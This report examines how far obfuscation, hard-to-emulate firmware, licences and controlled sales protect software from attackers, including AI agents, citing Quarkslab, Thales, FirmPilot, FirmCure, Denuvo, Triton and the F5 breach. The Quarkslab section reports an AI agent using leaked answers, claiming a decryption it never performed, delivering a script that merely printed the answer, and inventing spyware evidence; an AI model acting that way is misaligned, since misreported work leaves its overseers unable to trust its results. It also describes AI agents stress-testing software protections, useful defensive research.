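Quarkslab hid text in two small programs and built each in several versions, from unprotected to fully protected. It then told Claude Code to recover the text. Claude Code used Opus 4.6 in most sessions and Opus 5 in the later ones, with the usual analysis tools and no human help. The programs were built for a different kind of processor from the computer's, so the agent could not simply run them. Quarkslab would count a session as a win for the defence if the agent ran out of time after 80 minutes, gave up, or settled on a wrong answer. It chose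 80 minutes because agents were taking about 45 minutes on average to recover text from protected code.

Salim writes of the agent, "We never caught it defeating a protection." The agent looked for an easier way to get the hidden text than making the tangled code readable again, usually by getting the relevant part of the program to run and produce the text. Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation still works because nothing was ever deobfuscated. That doesn't much help the owner of the hidden text, since the agent often got it anyway.

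This approach works especially well on hidden text because the program has to reveal the text at some point. Running the program doesn't by itself expose an unknown flaw. The attacker needs an input that triggers the flaw, and obfuscation makes it hard to read the code that would suggest one. Avoiding the protection may therefore work less well for finding flaws, though Quarkslab did not test this.

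The agent also made things up. The researchers had accidentally left a list of the answers in one workspace, and the agent used it, then described a decryption it had never carried out. In other sessions it delivered a script that supposedly ran the protected code but only printed the answer. It mistook some of Quarkslab's anti-analysis checks for spyware and invented evidence to support this. Its reports sounded equally confident whether or not it had done the work.

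False answers waste an attacker's time, and Quarkslab suggests designing protections that encourage them, for instance by returning a believable wrong result instead of crashing. This should work best where the attacker cannot check an answer. Someone looking for flaws can often do so by running the program to see whether it fails, as SLYP did with its proofs of concept.

Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation is a "cost multiplier", while AI lets attackers do more work at once and continue overnight. The trial doesn't show how large the multiplier is. Salim calls the trial exploratory and reports no session count or success rate, and the leaked answers make some of the successes meaningless.

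Nicolò Altamura and Tim Blazytko, who specialize in removing obfuscation, describe agents' strengths similarly. The abstract of their June talk at Recon, *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), argues that models still don't understand obfuscated code perfectly but can now coordinate simplification tools across a whole program. If so, agents can undo some obfuscation as well as avoid it. This is compatible with Quarkslab's findings, since its agents had an easier route and no reason to undo the obfuscation.

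### Thales's test of its own product

*AI Vulnerability Detection Neutralized* (Bear, 2026) reports a test in which Thales planted 10 flaws in a small (161 KB) Windows program and told Claude Opus 4.7 that the program contained vulnerabilities. With access to Ghidra and IDA Pro, Opus found eight of the flaws in just over three minutes, using 342,000 tokens.

Thales then protected the same program with Sentinel and repeated the test. Opus worked for 6 hours and 43 minutes and used 332 million tokens, about 970 times as many as before. It requested three more tools, which the tester supplied, and wrote some of its own. It found none of the flaws and recommended stopping.

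The comparison sensibly used the same program, model and instructions in both runs. But Bear is a product manager at Thales, which sells the protection. Thales also chose the program, planted the flaws and reported only one run of each version. Flaws that a model finds in three minutes are probably simpler than those that survive in a mature product. Opus 4.7 is no longer among the strongest models, and GPT-6 Astra did well against a different set of protections that Spence and colleagues built.

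The result would be convincing only if someone with no stake in the product repeated it on several full-sized programs with real flaws, using several models and many runs. The testers should let agents feed the program many unusual inputs as well as read its code, because a planted memory error may still crash a program nobody can read. They should also switch the protections on one at a time and report how much they slow the software down, since a clinic, for example, may not accept a door that takes three seconds to open.

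An independent test should also include an attacker who has already studied other programs protected by Sentinel. Bear says Sentinel generates different protection code each time, so two protected copies of one program have nothing in common. If so, a vendor that protects each customer's copy separately would come close to Peter Swire's idea of shipping many versions.

### How long game copy protection lasts

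Makers of computer games have paid for this kind of protection for years, knowing that it usually fails in the end. Denuvo, the best-known product, makes it hard to "crack" a game by removing the check that the player has bought it. William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its first week earns about 20% less than it would have uncracked. The loss is about 5% if the crack comes after six weeks and close to nothing after 12.

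The effect fades because most sales come early. In an abstract quoted by The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*, Volckmann estimates that Denuvo protects an average of 15% of a game's total revenue, with a median of 20%. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that he sees little reason to keep it for more than three months, partly because players dislike its technical side effects. Most publishers don't release sales data, so Volckmann inferred sales from new Steam reviews and the number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

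How long the protection lasts varies widely. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, says that a cracker known as voices38 took a month to break the protection on Capcom's *Pragmata*, while a new Lego Batman game was cracked almost as soon as it went on sale. *Mortal Kombat 1* came out in 2023 but was not cracked until that September, when it was one of six games cracked within about a day. A publisher that paid for 12 weeks of protection would have got far more than it needed for *Mortal Kombat 1* and too little for the other two games.

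Lawsuits also provide some of the protection. Denuvo sued voices38 in September over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Ten days later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a separate group had shut down after a member expressed concern about legal action. Companies have someone to pursue because crackers publish under names they want people to recognise, whereas a criminal who finds a flaw in a clinic's booking server has every reason to keep it secret.

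A delay of 12 weeks is also worth less to the clinics than to a game publisher. The publisher has made most of its money by then, so it loses little if the protection then fails. The clinics may use the booking system for ten years, and an unfixed flaw stays just as dangerous throughout. The company could renew the protection with every update, but an attacker who had already found the flaw in an older copy would not need to start again.

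## Whether firmware that is hard to emulate stays out of reach

Firmware often fails to run on anything except its own hardware, which may give a device maker some protection even if it adds none to its code. Researchers who look for flaws in devices face the same difficulty as attackers, so their results show how far automated tools can overcome it. In 2026, a tool built on AI agents doubled the success rate for Linux devices, but the smallest devices remained much harder.

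### Why firmware fails away from its device

Many routers, cameras and similar devices run a version of Linux, an operating system also common on servers. *FIRMCURE* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100 firmware images, the files that contain a device's software, and found that emulation can fail at any stage of startup.

The emulator first has to imitate the right processor. One Wavlink router crashed at once because the emulator was imitating a different model. The system then has to open its files, and a D-Link router failed here because some links between its files were broken. After that, start-up scripts prepare the device, and they often check for parts that the emulator doesn't have. A TRENDnet router stopped at such a check, so the rest of the script didn't run. In two Tenda routers, a similar check was inside a compiled program. A TP-Link camera kept waiting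 for a marker file that never appeared.

Missing settings, such as the device's region or network address, cause many of the other failures. Shen and colleagues describe an ASUS router whose firmware looked up 198 stored settings. Their FirmPilot system had to supply plausible values before the router's web page would appear. Even when everything else works, the web server may be unreachable because it is listening on a network connection that exists in the real device but not in the emulator.

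Shen and colleagues measured how much these problems matter by switching off parts of FirmPilot. The full system got a web service running on 5,256 images. When they replaced the part that works out missing settings with fixed default values, 2,003 of those images stopped working. Doing the same to the part that works out the network set-up stopped 1,558 from working, and 1,484 images needed both parts. One problem can also hide another. A missing setting may not show up in the logs until the start-up script has got past a missing component, so a tool has to restart the firmware and check again after each change.

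### What an attacker loses without a running copy

An attacker who can't run the door controller's firmware can still read it. Reading firmware is also easier to do at scale than running it. *Mens Sana In Corpore Sano* (Helmke, Padilla and Aschenbruck, 2024) contrasts a study that compared code in 5,000 firmware images with one that needed real devices and covered three.

Reading firmware code can be enough to find known flaws. *Unveiling IoT Security in Reality* (Nino, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared code from about 3,000 small-device firmware images against published software libraries and, without running any of the firmware, found 14 known vulnerabilities affecting 191 images. New flaws are harder to find, but Anthropic's Mythos model found some in smartphone firmware.

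Without a running copy of the firmware or a device to test on, an attacker can't confirm a flaw or try again after a failure. Being able to do both helped the agents a lot in Lee and colleagues' Windows tests. Checking matters even more with device firmware, because a suspicious piece of code may belong to a service that the clinic's settings switch off, or another program may reject the dangerous input before it arrives. The attacker would have to make the first attempt on a real clinic's door, where a failure might leave the door stuck and bring someone to look at it.

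### Automated tools before AI agents

Researchers have been automating firmware emulation for about ten years. Firmadyne, released in 2016, replaced the device's Linux kernel with one its designers had adapted for emulation, and imitated the memory that stores the device's settings. Unpacking the firmware images was a major obstacle even before emulation. According to *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (2022), the Firmadyne researchers unpacked 8,893 of 23,035 images, or 39%, so they could not have emulated more than that.

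FirmAE followed in 2020 with five general strategies for getting past emulation failures, based on a study of failures in 437 images. It got a web service running on 79.4% of the 1,122 images in its own public test set. Greenhouse, from 2023, runs one program, such as the web server, instead of starting the whole device, and lets the host computer's operating system answer that program's requests. It recognises eight kinds of obstacle and has ten prepared responses. Greenhouse and FirmAE each got a web service working on only two of the 21 images that Hong and colleagues chose for their test.

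All these tools depend on rules that people wrote after seeing particular failures. When a device fails in a new way, the tool stops, and someone has to study the firmware by hand.

### FirmPilot and the problem of unfamiliar devices

FirmPilot uses AI agents to read the logs, suggest what is missing and choose the next change. The agents can only choose from a fixed set of changes, and FirmPilot restarts the firmware to check each result. Shen and colleagues tested it in July 2026 on 10,033 firmware images from nine manufacturers. FirmPilot got a web service running on 52.39% of them, compared with 25.49% for FirmAE.

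FirmAE scores much higher on its own test set than on other images, which shows how badly its rules transfer. The table gives the share of images in each set with a reachable web service, with separate figures for three manufacturers that appear in both.

| Images | Number | FirmAE | FirmPilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FirmAE's test set | 1,122 | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Larger set | 10,033 | 25.5% | 52.4% |
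| D-Link in FirmAE's test set | 262 | 88.2% | 90.1% |
| D-Link in the larger set | 1,909 | 6.8% | 30.1% |
| Netgear in FirmAE's test set | 375 | 89.6% | 92.0% |
| Netgear in the larger set | 2,551 | 34.5% | 65.8% |
| Linksys in FirmAE's test set | 55 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| Linksys in the larger set | 173 | 0.0% | 53.2% |

A different mix of manufacturers can't explain the fall, since FirmAE's success rate for D-Link alone dropped from 88% to 7%. FirmPilot's results fell too, though less steeply. Success rates on other companies' routers are therefore weak evidence about whether an unusual device's firmware can be emulated.

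The larger set also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Helmke and colleagues assembled it from 14,583 files, excluding 3,670 that they could not unpack. If those had counted as failures, and FirmPilot had done equally well on the rest, its success rate would have been about 39%. But 1,675 of FirmPilot's 4,777 failures occurred while it was extracting or registering files, although Helmke and colleagues had already unpacked every image with another tool. Better file handling might fix some of these failures without any advance in emulation.

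A general coding agent did much worse than FirmPilot. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Code the same files, basic tools and 40-minute limit, and it got a web service running on 5.43% of the images, using about 290 times as much text per image as FirmPilot. All the agents in the study, including Claude Code, ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an earlier version of the DeepSeek model in the Windows kernel tests, so the result is little evidence of what a general agent would do with one of the strongest models of late 2026. Even with the weaker model, Claude Code succeeded on 231 images where FirmPilot failed.

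The time limit in these studies suits a researcher with thousands of images, but someone who wants to attack one clinic's door controller can spend weeks on it. The failure rates therefore exaggerate how well a particular product resists a determined attacker. They are a better guide to how well products resist attackers who want any vulnerable device and can move on when one fails.

### FirmCure's results on 21 devices

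Hong and colleagues reported a much higher success rate in June 2026. Their system, FirmCure, first uses an AI agent to separate the programs that matter from those that only deal with missing hardware. Other agents then diagnose failures while the firmware starts and runs. All 21 images in the test opened a network port, and 19 (90.5%) ran a web service that could handle real requests such as logging in. The best of the three older tools tested managed four.

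With only 21 images, the true success rate could differ from the measured one by chance alone, and could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The choice of images is a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues picked them by hand for variety and included all six devices they had used to illustrate why existing tools fail, so they knew about some of the obstacles in the test before they measured FirmCure's performance. FirmAE succeeded on 9.5% of these images, compared with about 25% of the larger set, which suggests that they were unusually hard for the older tools. FirmCure's results are good evidence that AI agents can overcome obstacles that defeat fixed rules, but its 90.5% success rate is not a reliable estimate of how often it would succeed on other devices.

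The two routers the agents failed on were a Xiaomi and a Netgear, which Hong and colleagues describe as newer and more complex. In both, the web service depended on several of the manufacturer's other programs, and the agents spent most of their 45 minutes on plausible repairs that didn't work. Newer devices may therefore be harder to emulate than these results suggest. FirmPilot's test can't show whether they are, because its images date from June 2023 or earlier.

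Hong and colleagues also used FirmCure to reproduce ten known security flaws, seven of them in two routers that none of the older tools could run. For those two routers, the difficulty of emulation had been a real obstacle, and FirmCure removed it. The five new flaws they found are weaker evidence of this, because all of them were in one Totolink router that FirmAE, a tool from 2020, could already run, so somebody could have found them without FirmCure.

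Neither cost nor time is likely to discourage anyone. For the six images whose costs Hong and colleagues published, FirmCure's use of the AI model cost an average of $2.18 per image, and no image took more than half an hour.

### A working service is not a faithful copy

Shen and colleagues counted an image as a success if its web service gave any recognisable reply, including a login page or a redirection to another address. Such a reply is enough to start testing, but it shows little about the rest of the device. In the door controller, the settings page might work while the code that reads cards and moves the lock had no hardware to connect to. An attacker could then test the page without learning anything about the card reader.

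FirmCure's test of a working service is stricter, but the emulated copy still differs from the device. FirmCure replaces the original kernel with a similar one, so it can't reveal flaws in the original. It also can't reveal flaws that depend on special hardware, such as an encryption chip. Some programs run only because FirmCure has skipped a check or supplied a missing value, and a flaw that appears under those conditions might not exist in a real device.

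These copies are still useful for finding flaws. Shen and colleagues ran a collection of known attacks on FirmPilot's 5,256 working images and confirmed 193 results by hand. Thirty were known vulnerabilities, and the other 163 were weaknesses in how devices check logins, such as factory passwords that still worked. The researchers also sent the services large numbers of unusual inputs and recorded possible crashes in 1,565 images, but they didn't establish how many came from real flaws.

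### Small microcontrollers

Many smaller devices don't run Linux. They are built around a microcontroller, a single chip that combines a modest processor, memory and connections to components such as radios and sensors. As *FirmReBugger* (2026) explains, typically no operating system sits between the firmware and the chip, so a tool can't use FirmAE and FirmCure's method of substituting a standard Linux kernel. A simple door controller could well be one of these devices.

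*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Emulation-Based Dynamic Analysis Research* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of emulation for these devices. The researchers collected 4,571 real firmware images for a common family of microcontrollers and tried the existing tools that need only the firmware.

The first difficulty was working out where in memory the program belongs, which a Linux program file normally records but a microcontroller image often doesn't. The best tool gave a plausible answer for 2,468 images. Li and colleagues tried to start those and could test only 1,580, or about 35% of the original set, with at least one tool. An hour of automatic testing reached about 10% of the code on average.

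Most of the crashes from these tests were worthless. One tool, Fuzzware, reported 211,775, and Li and colleagues attribute about 70% of them to a wrong map of the device's memory. They randomly sampled 100 crashes from tests that reached at least a tenth of the code, and a diagnostic tool suggested causes for 98. They checked those 98 by hand and found that the emulator had caused every one. If the sample was typical, real flaws probably make up less than about 3% of such crashes.

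False crashes would seriously handicap an AI agent. In the Windows kernel tests, an agent could check its work by seeing whether the computer crashed. With emulated firmware, the emulator itself may cause the crash, and an agent that trusts the crash will report a flaw that doesn't exist. To tell the difference, an attacker needs either a real device or a much better emulator.

Better imitations of hardware are possible, though they take more work. *Reactive Peripheral Modeling for Faithful Firmware Rehosting* (Wang, Hofhammer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual ones fail, using Bluetooth as an example. When a real radio receives a message, it puts the data in memory, sets a marker showing that it has arrived, and interrupts the processor. Older tools imitate each of these events separately, often with random values. The firmware may then respond to a message that isn't there, or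 never receive the signal it needs to continue.

Wang and colleagues instead used the chip's manuals to write rules for what each component does and in what order. They tested 18 pieces of Bluetooth firmware, some of which contained a closed-source commercial product. On average, their system reached more than 2.6 times as much code as the best earlier tools. It also found five previously unknown flaws in code that runs only after two devices have connected, a stage the earlier tools rarely reached. An attacker within radio range could use these flaws to disrupt a device.

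Adapting the system to firmware for small computer-controlled milling machines, which runs on a different family of chips, took the researchers about four hours of manual work. That would add up for someone testing thousands of different products, but it hardly protects any one product from a skilled attacker who has the manuals.

Neither study tested whether AI agents could do this work alone. Li and colleagues left out tools that need manuals or source code, including FlexEmu, which uses a language model to build imitations of components from the manufacturer's published code. Their 35% is therefore more comparable to FirmAE's result for Linux devices than to FirmPilot's. Agents that can read a chip's manual might improve on it considerably, as agents did for Linux devices, but nobody has shown this on a comparable set of images.

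### Industrial hardware

There is much less evidence about industrial controllers, such as those that run factories and power stations. Li and colleagues excluded emulators for industrial systems because these usually need extensive manual adaptation to one platform. FirmPilot's test covered consumer network devices. Hong and colleagues believe that FirmCure could easily be adapted to industrial controllers, but they tested it on routers, cameras and other connected consumer devices. The milling-machine firmware is the closest these studies come to industrial equipment, and it is much simpler than a power station's control system.

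Unusual components and private documentation probably make industrial firmware harder to emulate than a home router's. But the lack of published successes is weak evidence that it can't be emulated. Helmke and colleagues note that access to firmware is often restricted in industrial settings, so outside researchers have had fewer chances to try. An operator shouldn't assume that a well-funded attacker would have the same difficulty getting access.

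### Encrypted and unavailable firmware

Encryption can stop an attacker who has only the downloaded file from reading or running the firmware. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) found no effective method for analysing encrypted firmware automatically.

Few manufacturers seem to have used this protection, at least until recently. In that study, 123 of 34,136 images (about 0.4%) were encrypted, and 113 of those were for cameras from one company, Foscam. Of the 3,692 distinct microcontroller images that Nino and colleagues collected, 21 (0.57%) were encrypted or compressed.

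The true share may be higher. Nino and colleagues identified firmware by looking for known patterns, which encryption can hide, so they may have discarded encrypted files without recognising them. Other studies report many more files that researchers could not open. *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* reports that 7,335 of 18,020 images could not be unpacked, and that 4,277 of these were either encrypted or not based on Linux. The paper therefore identified at most about 24% of all its images as encrypted, and possibly far fewer. *Emulation-Based Fuzzing of Encrypted Firmware* (2025) describes encryption as increasingly common but gives no figure.

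A manufacturer can also stop offering its firmware for download. *Superspreaders* (2021) identified 70 manufacturers whose devices had been infected by malware and found that 53% offered firmware or other software on their websites. Cisco puts some of its firmware behind a login page, according to Helmke and colleagues. Makers of small devices rarely publish firmware on their websites, but Nino and colleagues found thousands of images in the phone apps that control those devices, or on the update servers the apps contact. If the door controller has an app for the clinic's manager, the company may be distributing the firmware without thinking of it as public.

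Once firmware has been public, withdrawing it reduces access only slowly. A year after assembling their collection, Helmke and colleagues tried to download it again as an outsider would and recovered 10,883 of 10,913 images, almost all from the original links. By the time of FirmPilot's test, 880 could no longer be downloaded from the recorded addresses, but more than 90% still could. *AutoFirm* (2024), which gathered 6,901 images from 21 manufacturers, describes changes in availability as a significant problem for large studies. These changes matter less to an attacker who needs only one image and may find it in an archive.

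Encryption and restricted downloads work best when a company uses both from the first release, because attackers can still study any unencrypted version it published earlier.

### Buying the device

An attacker who buys the device doesn't need to emulate it. The real door controller has the right processor, components and stored settings, so a crash on it can't be an artifact of emulation. It also contains the firmware, so a buyer may be able to extract a copy even if the manufacturer never published one. Hong and colleagues treat extraction from a physical device as an ordinary way to obtain a firmware image.

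Testing on a device has disadvantages. Li and colleagues point out that a device's limited processor makes automatic testing slow, and that an emulator can run many copies at once. It is also harder to see what is happening inside a chip than inside an emulator. Some researchers combine the two methods by running the code on a computer and sending requests for missing components to a real device, so they don't have to imitate those components.

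When a product is cheap, difficult emulation mainly hinders people who want to search thousands of device models without buying them. An attacker interested in one router or door controller can avoid the problem by buying the device. Emulation matters more when the equipment is expensive, scarce or available only to approved customers, because the attacker may have the firmware but no hardware to run it on.

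## Whether licences and controlled sales keep software from attackers

Some companies sell only to approved customers and forbid them to reverse-engineer the product. These restrictions mostly affect people who obey rules. The need for scarce, expensive equipment keeps out more attackers than a contract does, though well-funded attackers have overcome that barrier too. Even a vendor that strictly controls its sales can have its source code stolen, and attackers can learn from its security updates where the flaws were.

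### What contracts and copyright law forbid

Many commercial licences ban reverse engineering, but a licence binds only the people who accept it, and the vendor can sue only people it can identify. In the United States, vendors can enforce the ban against known customers. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld such a ban even though copyright law alone might have allowed the reverse engineering. European law is more permissive. The EU's Software Directive of 2009 lets a lawful user observe, study and test how a program works, whatever the contract says, but allows decompiling only for limited purposes.

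Section 1201 of US copyright law, enacted in 1998, applies even to people who have never agreed to a licence. It forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including programs. Decompiling an unprotected binary doesn't bypass such a measure, but decrypting the firmware of the clinics' door controller might well do so. The section also forbids supplying other people with tools for bypassing these measures.

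Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing access controls on copyrighted works, has a permanent exemption for security testing done with permission from the computer's owner or operator. Since 2015 the Librarian of Congress has also granted a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, which comes up for renewal every three years. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator, work in a setting designed to avoid harm to the public, and use the results mainly to improve security.

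This exemption lifts only the ban on bypassing protection. It doesn't cancel a contract or excuse breaking other laws, such as those against computer hacking. A researcher who buys a door controller from a shop and decrypts its firmware to look for flaws could therefore comply with section 1201 and still breach the licence. If the company sells only to approved clinics, the researcher may be unable to get the controller at all, because the exemption gives nobody a right to obtain the product.

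Vendors can remove most of these obstacles by giving permission, and many do so through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic followed the rules of each vendor's bounty programme and worked entirely offline when it used its Mythos model to look for flaws in closed products. A criminal group would ignore such rules. A vendor that bans analysis and has no bounty programme may therefore receive fewer reports of flaws without much reducing the number of attackers.

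### Who the restrictions keep out

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each restriction hinders different people.

| Who wants the software | Contract ban on analysis | Sales only to approved customers | Scarce or expensive equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist | Deters some, especially those who publish under a known name | Usually keeps them out | Usually keeps them out |
| Criminal group | Little effect | A nuisance, since stolen and resold copies may exist | Often makes the attack unprofitable |
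| State agency | Little effect | Little effect | Adds cost and time |
| Good-faith researcher | Strong effect unless the vendor gives permission | Strong effect unless the vendor or a customer helps | Strong effect without a sponsor |

Legal threats work best against people who want recognition, as the lawsuit over cracked games suggested. They also work on researchers, who need to publish under their own names and usually have an employer that the vendor can complain to. They are less likely to deter a state agency, which doesn't need to publish and has no employer to receive a complaint.

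Checking customers before selling to them is more useful than a contract ban, because it can stop a stranger from getting a copy at all. But it becomes less reliable as the number of customers grows, because any of them could let a copy escape through a break-in, a careless employee or a resale, and the vendor may never find out. Suppose each customer has an independent 1% chance of letting a copy escape each year. With n customers, the chance that at least one copy escapes within a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5% for five customers, 63% for 100, and close to certainty for 1,000. Even with five customers, the chance over ten years is about 40%.

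An attacker also doesn't need a copy of a protected product, or the ability to analyse it, if they can buy an attack on it from someone else. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors, which develop attacks and sell them to customers, than to governments' own espionage groups. Google had not seen this in any earlier year.

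Charrier and colleagues also think that Chinese espionage groups have become better at sharing attacks with each other. In the past, only the best-resourced groups had zero-day attacks, and they did not share them. If one group with access to restricted software can now supply several without it, the restriction has to stop the most capable attacker, because keeping out only the average one achieves much less.

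### Attacks on network appliances

Firewalls, VPN gateways (which let staff connect from outside) and similar appliances sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Their makers usually keep the source code private and sell the products under commercial licences. If these restrictions were enough to keep attackers from finding flaws, the products should be fairly safe.

Attackers often target security and networking products made for businesses. Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, and 43 of them (48%) were in business products, the highest number and share it has recorded. Of those 43, 21 were in security and networking products. Fourteen of the 90 zero-days were in devices at the edge of a network. Charrier and colleagues think this is an undercount, because most such devices can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an attack.

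The attackers included criminals as well as states. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten of the year's zero-days to espionage groups linked to China and nine to groups that were probably or certainly after money, up from five in 2024. In one criminal campaign, attackers exploited an unknown flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, an expensive licensed product that companies use to manage their operations. They were using the flaw by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a fix, and later sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations. Licensing did not prevent the attack, though it is not known how the attackers obtained a copy to study or whether they needed one.

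Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the cases where investigators knew the method, and by misusing credentials in 13%. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), this was the first time in the annual report's 19 years that software flaws were a more common way in than stolen credentials. These figures cover both open and closed software.

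Network devices account for a smaller part of the total. According to Eclypsium (2026), which sells protection for such devices, the full Verizon study found VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches involved in 5% of breaches, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Part of the rise came from a change in how Verizon classified remote-access cases. The previous edition reported 22% for edge devices and VPNs, up from 3%, but SecurityWeek's account shows that this was their share of attacks on software flaws, not of all breaches.

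These appliances show that private code and a licence do not make a popular product safe. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg* goes further, taking them as proof that hiding code has failed and advising vendors to assume that obscurity gives "zero protection". The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because there is no open version of the same appliance, sold to the same customers, to compare it with. Attackers have strong reasons to choose these products however hard they are to analyse. An appliance accepts traffic from the whole internet and often has access to the network behind it, and an intruder can stay hidden in it for months.

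How much closing the source code helps also depends on the kind of flaw. Charrier and colleagues found that many flaws in security and networking products came from basic failures, such as not checking input properly or not confirming that a user had permission. An attacker can sometimes find such mistakes by experimenting with the product, even without its source code. Closing the code may do more to hide subtle flaws, and a study of successful attacks wouldn't include flaws that nobody found.

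Attackers were already breaking into licensed, closed products in large numbers before models could analyse stripped binaries as well as they do now, and AI probably had little to do with most of these break-ins. Verizon's data ends in November 2025, before the strongest hacking models appeared. Attackers in its study did use AI for many tasks, including vulnerability research, but less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware Verizon observed used techniques that were rare in existing malware.

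### Scarce industrial equipment

Anyone with enough money can buy a firewall, and many such appliances also come as software that runs on an ordinary server. The controllers used in factories and power stations are harder to get because they cost more and fewer people sell them. An attacker who gets one also learns little from it about the plant it is meant to run. The two best-documented attacks on such equipment, Stuxnet and Triton, seem to have come from groups with the resources of a state.

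Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment machines by reprogramming their Siemens controllers. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* estimates that a core team of five to ten people developed it over six months. The estimate leaves out managers, quality testers and the people who would have had to set up systems mirroring the target. Symantec inferred this from the program itself, so its account shows what the attackers must have needed but not where they got it.

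The Triton malware attacked Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which shut down an industrial process when it becomes dangerous. The controllers communicate with engineers' computers through a private protocol called TriStation. SecurityWeek reports that the protocol had no public documentation, but that Schneider's engineering software implemented it. Anyone with that software could therefore study the protocol without the specification.

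It is still unclear how the attackers got the software and the controller. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack*, the security company FireEye at first suspected that they had bought both. SecurityWeek adds that they may have borrowed them. Reid Wightman, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, told Dark Reading that the attackers probably needed the hardware to create and test the malware. FireEye found the code it studied on VirusTotal, a site where people upload files to check for malware, so an attacker may not have needed to buy everything.

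The attackers could not learn everything about the plant from the equipment they had. FireEye said the engineering software would not have shown them which firmware version the plant was using. The attack became known after it shut down the plant's process, but the accounts do not establish that a difference between the test equipment and the plant's controllers caused the shutdown. Even if a vendor sells the same controller to thousands of customers, an operator can keep its own versions and settings private, and an attacker can't get them by buying the product.

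FireEye later attributed the intrusion behind Triton to a Russian government-owned research institute in Moscow. The company also found an environment where the group tested malware. According to FireEye's attribution post on Google Cloud's site, the files from 2014 that it traced there were copies of an ordinary network tool, which the group kept changing so that antivirus programs would miss it. That shows patience and planning, but it is not evidence of where the group got a Triconex controller.

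Both cases fit the view that scarcity keeps out weaker attackers, but they are weak evidence for it because there are only two, and weaker groups may have had no reason to try. A criminal gang has little to gain from damaging centrifuges, and it can extort money from a factory by encrypting its office computers. Keeping equipment scarce also does not stop an attacker who can take over the operator's own controls. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine largely by operating the power companies' control software remotely.

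AI could reduce the work that Symantec described, since a model can read an undocumented protocol and write much of the code, but attackers would still need the controller. Emulation might eventually replace it, though there is little published evidence of that for industrial equipment. For now, controlled sales are probably more likely to keep some attackers from getting specialised industrial equipment than firewalls, provided that the vendor also watches the second-hand market.

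### The theft of F5's source code

The Seattle company F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that many large companies and governments use to direct traffic to their applications and control who can reach them. F5 discovered on 9 August 2025 that attackers had broken into its systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025), and made the breach public on 15 October. In a filing with the US securities regulator, F5 said that the intruders had gained long-term access to its BIG-IP development system and had taken parts of the source code and information about flaws it was still working on.

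Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that attackers linked to China had been in F5's network for at least 12 months. Charrier and colleagues describe a wider campaign of this kind in 2025, in which espionage groups linked to China broke into technology companies and may have taken source code and design documents. They think the groups could use such material to find new flaws and then attack the companies' customers.

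If the intruders who spent a year inside F5 were after its source code, then capable attackers consider source code worth stealing even when they could buy the binary. That would be some of the better evidence that closing source code makes their work harder. But the intruders may have wanted other things more. They also took a list of unfixed flaws, which would save them from having to search the code, and files that contained notes about customers.

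An emergency directive from the US cyber defence agency, CISA, warned that the stolen source code gave the thieves a "technical advantage", because they could study it for mistakes in logic and unknown flaws, and develop attacks for particular targets. The directive, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), described an imminent threat to federal networks. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use, gave providers until 22 October to install the updates, deal with any management pages open to the internet and disconnect devices that F5 no longer supported.

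A week after the announcement, F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws in the stolen files. Two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, had found no evidence that the intruders had altered the source code or the systems that build it. Customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times. In response to the theft, F5 also promised to start a bug bounty programme, which would invite more outsiders to look for flaws.

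Early measurements showed little sign of a wave of attacks. GreyNoise (2025), which operates decoy systems to observe internet traffic, recorded more scanning for BIG-IP devices from the evening of 15 October. Most of it came from researchers and academic institutions, and GreyNoise saw very few attempts to run code on the devices. It had also recorded unusual scanning on 23 September and 14 October, but warned that none of this was necessarily connected with the theft. A careful spy who had found a new flaw would use it against a few chosen targets, so decoys would probably miss it.

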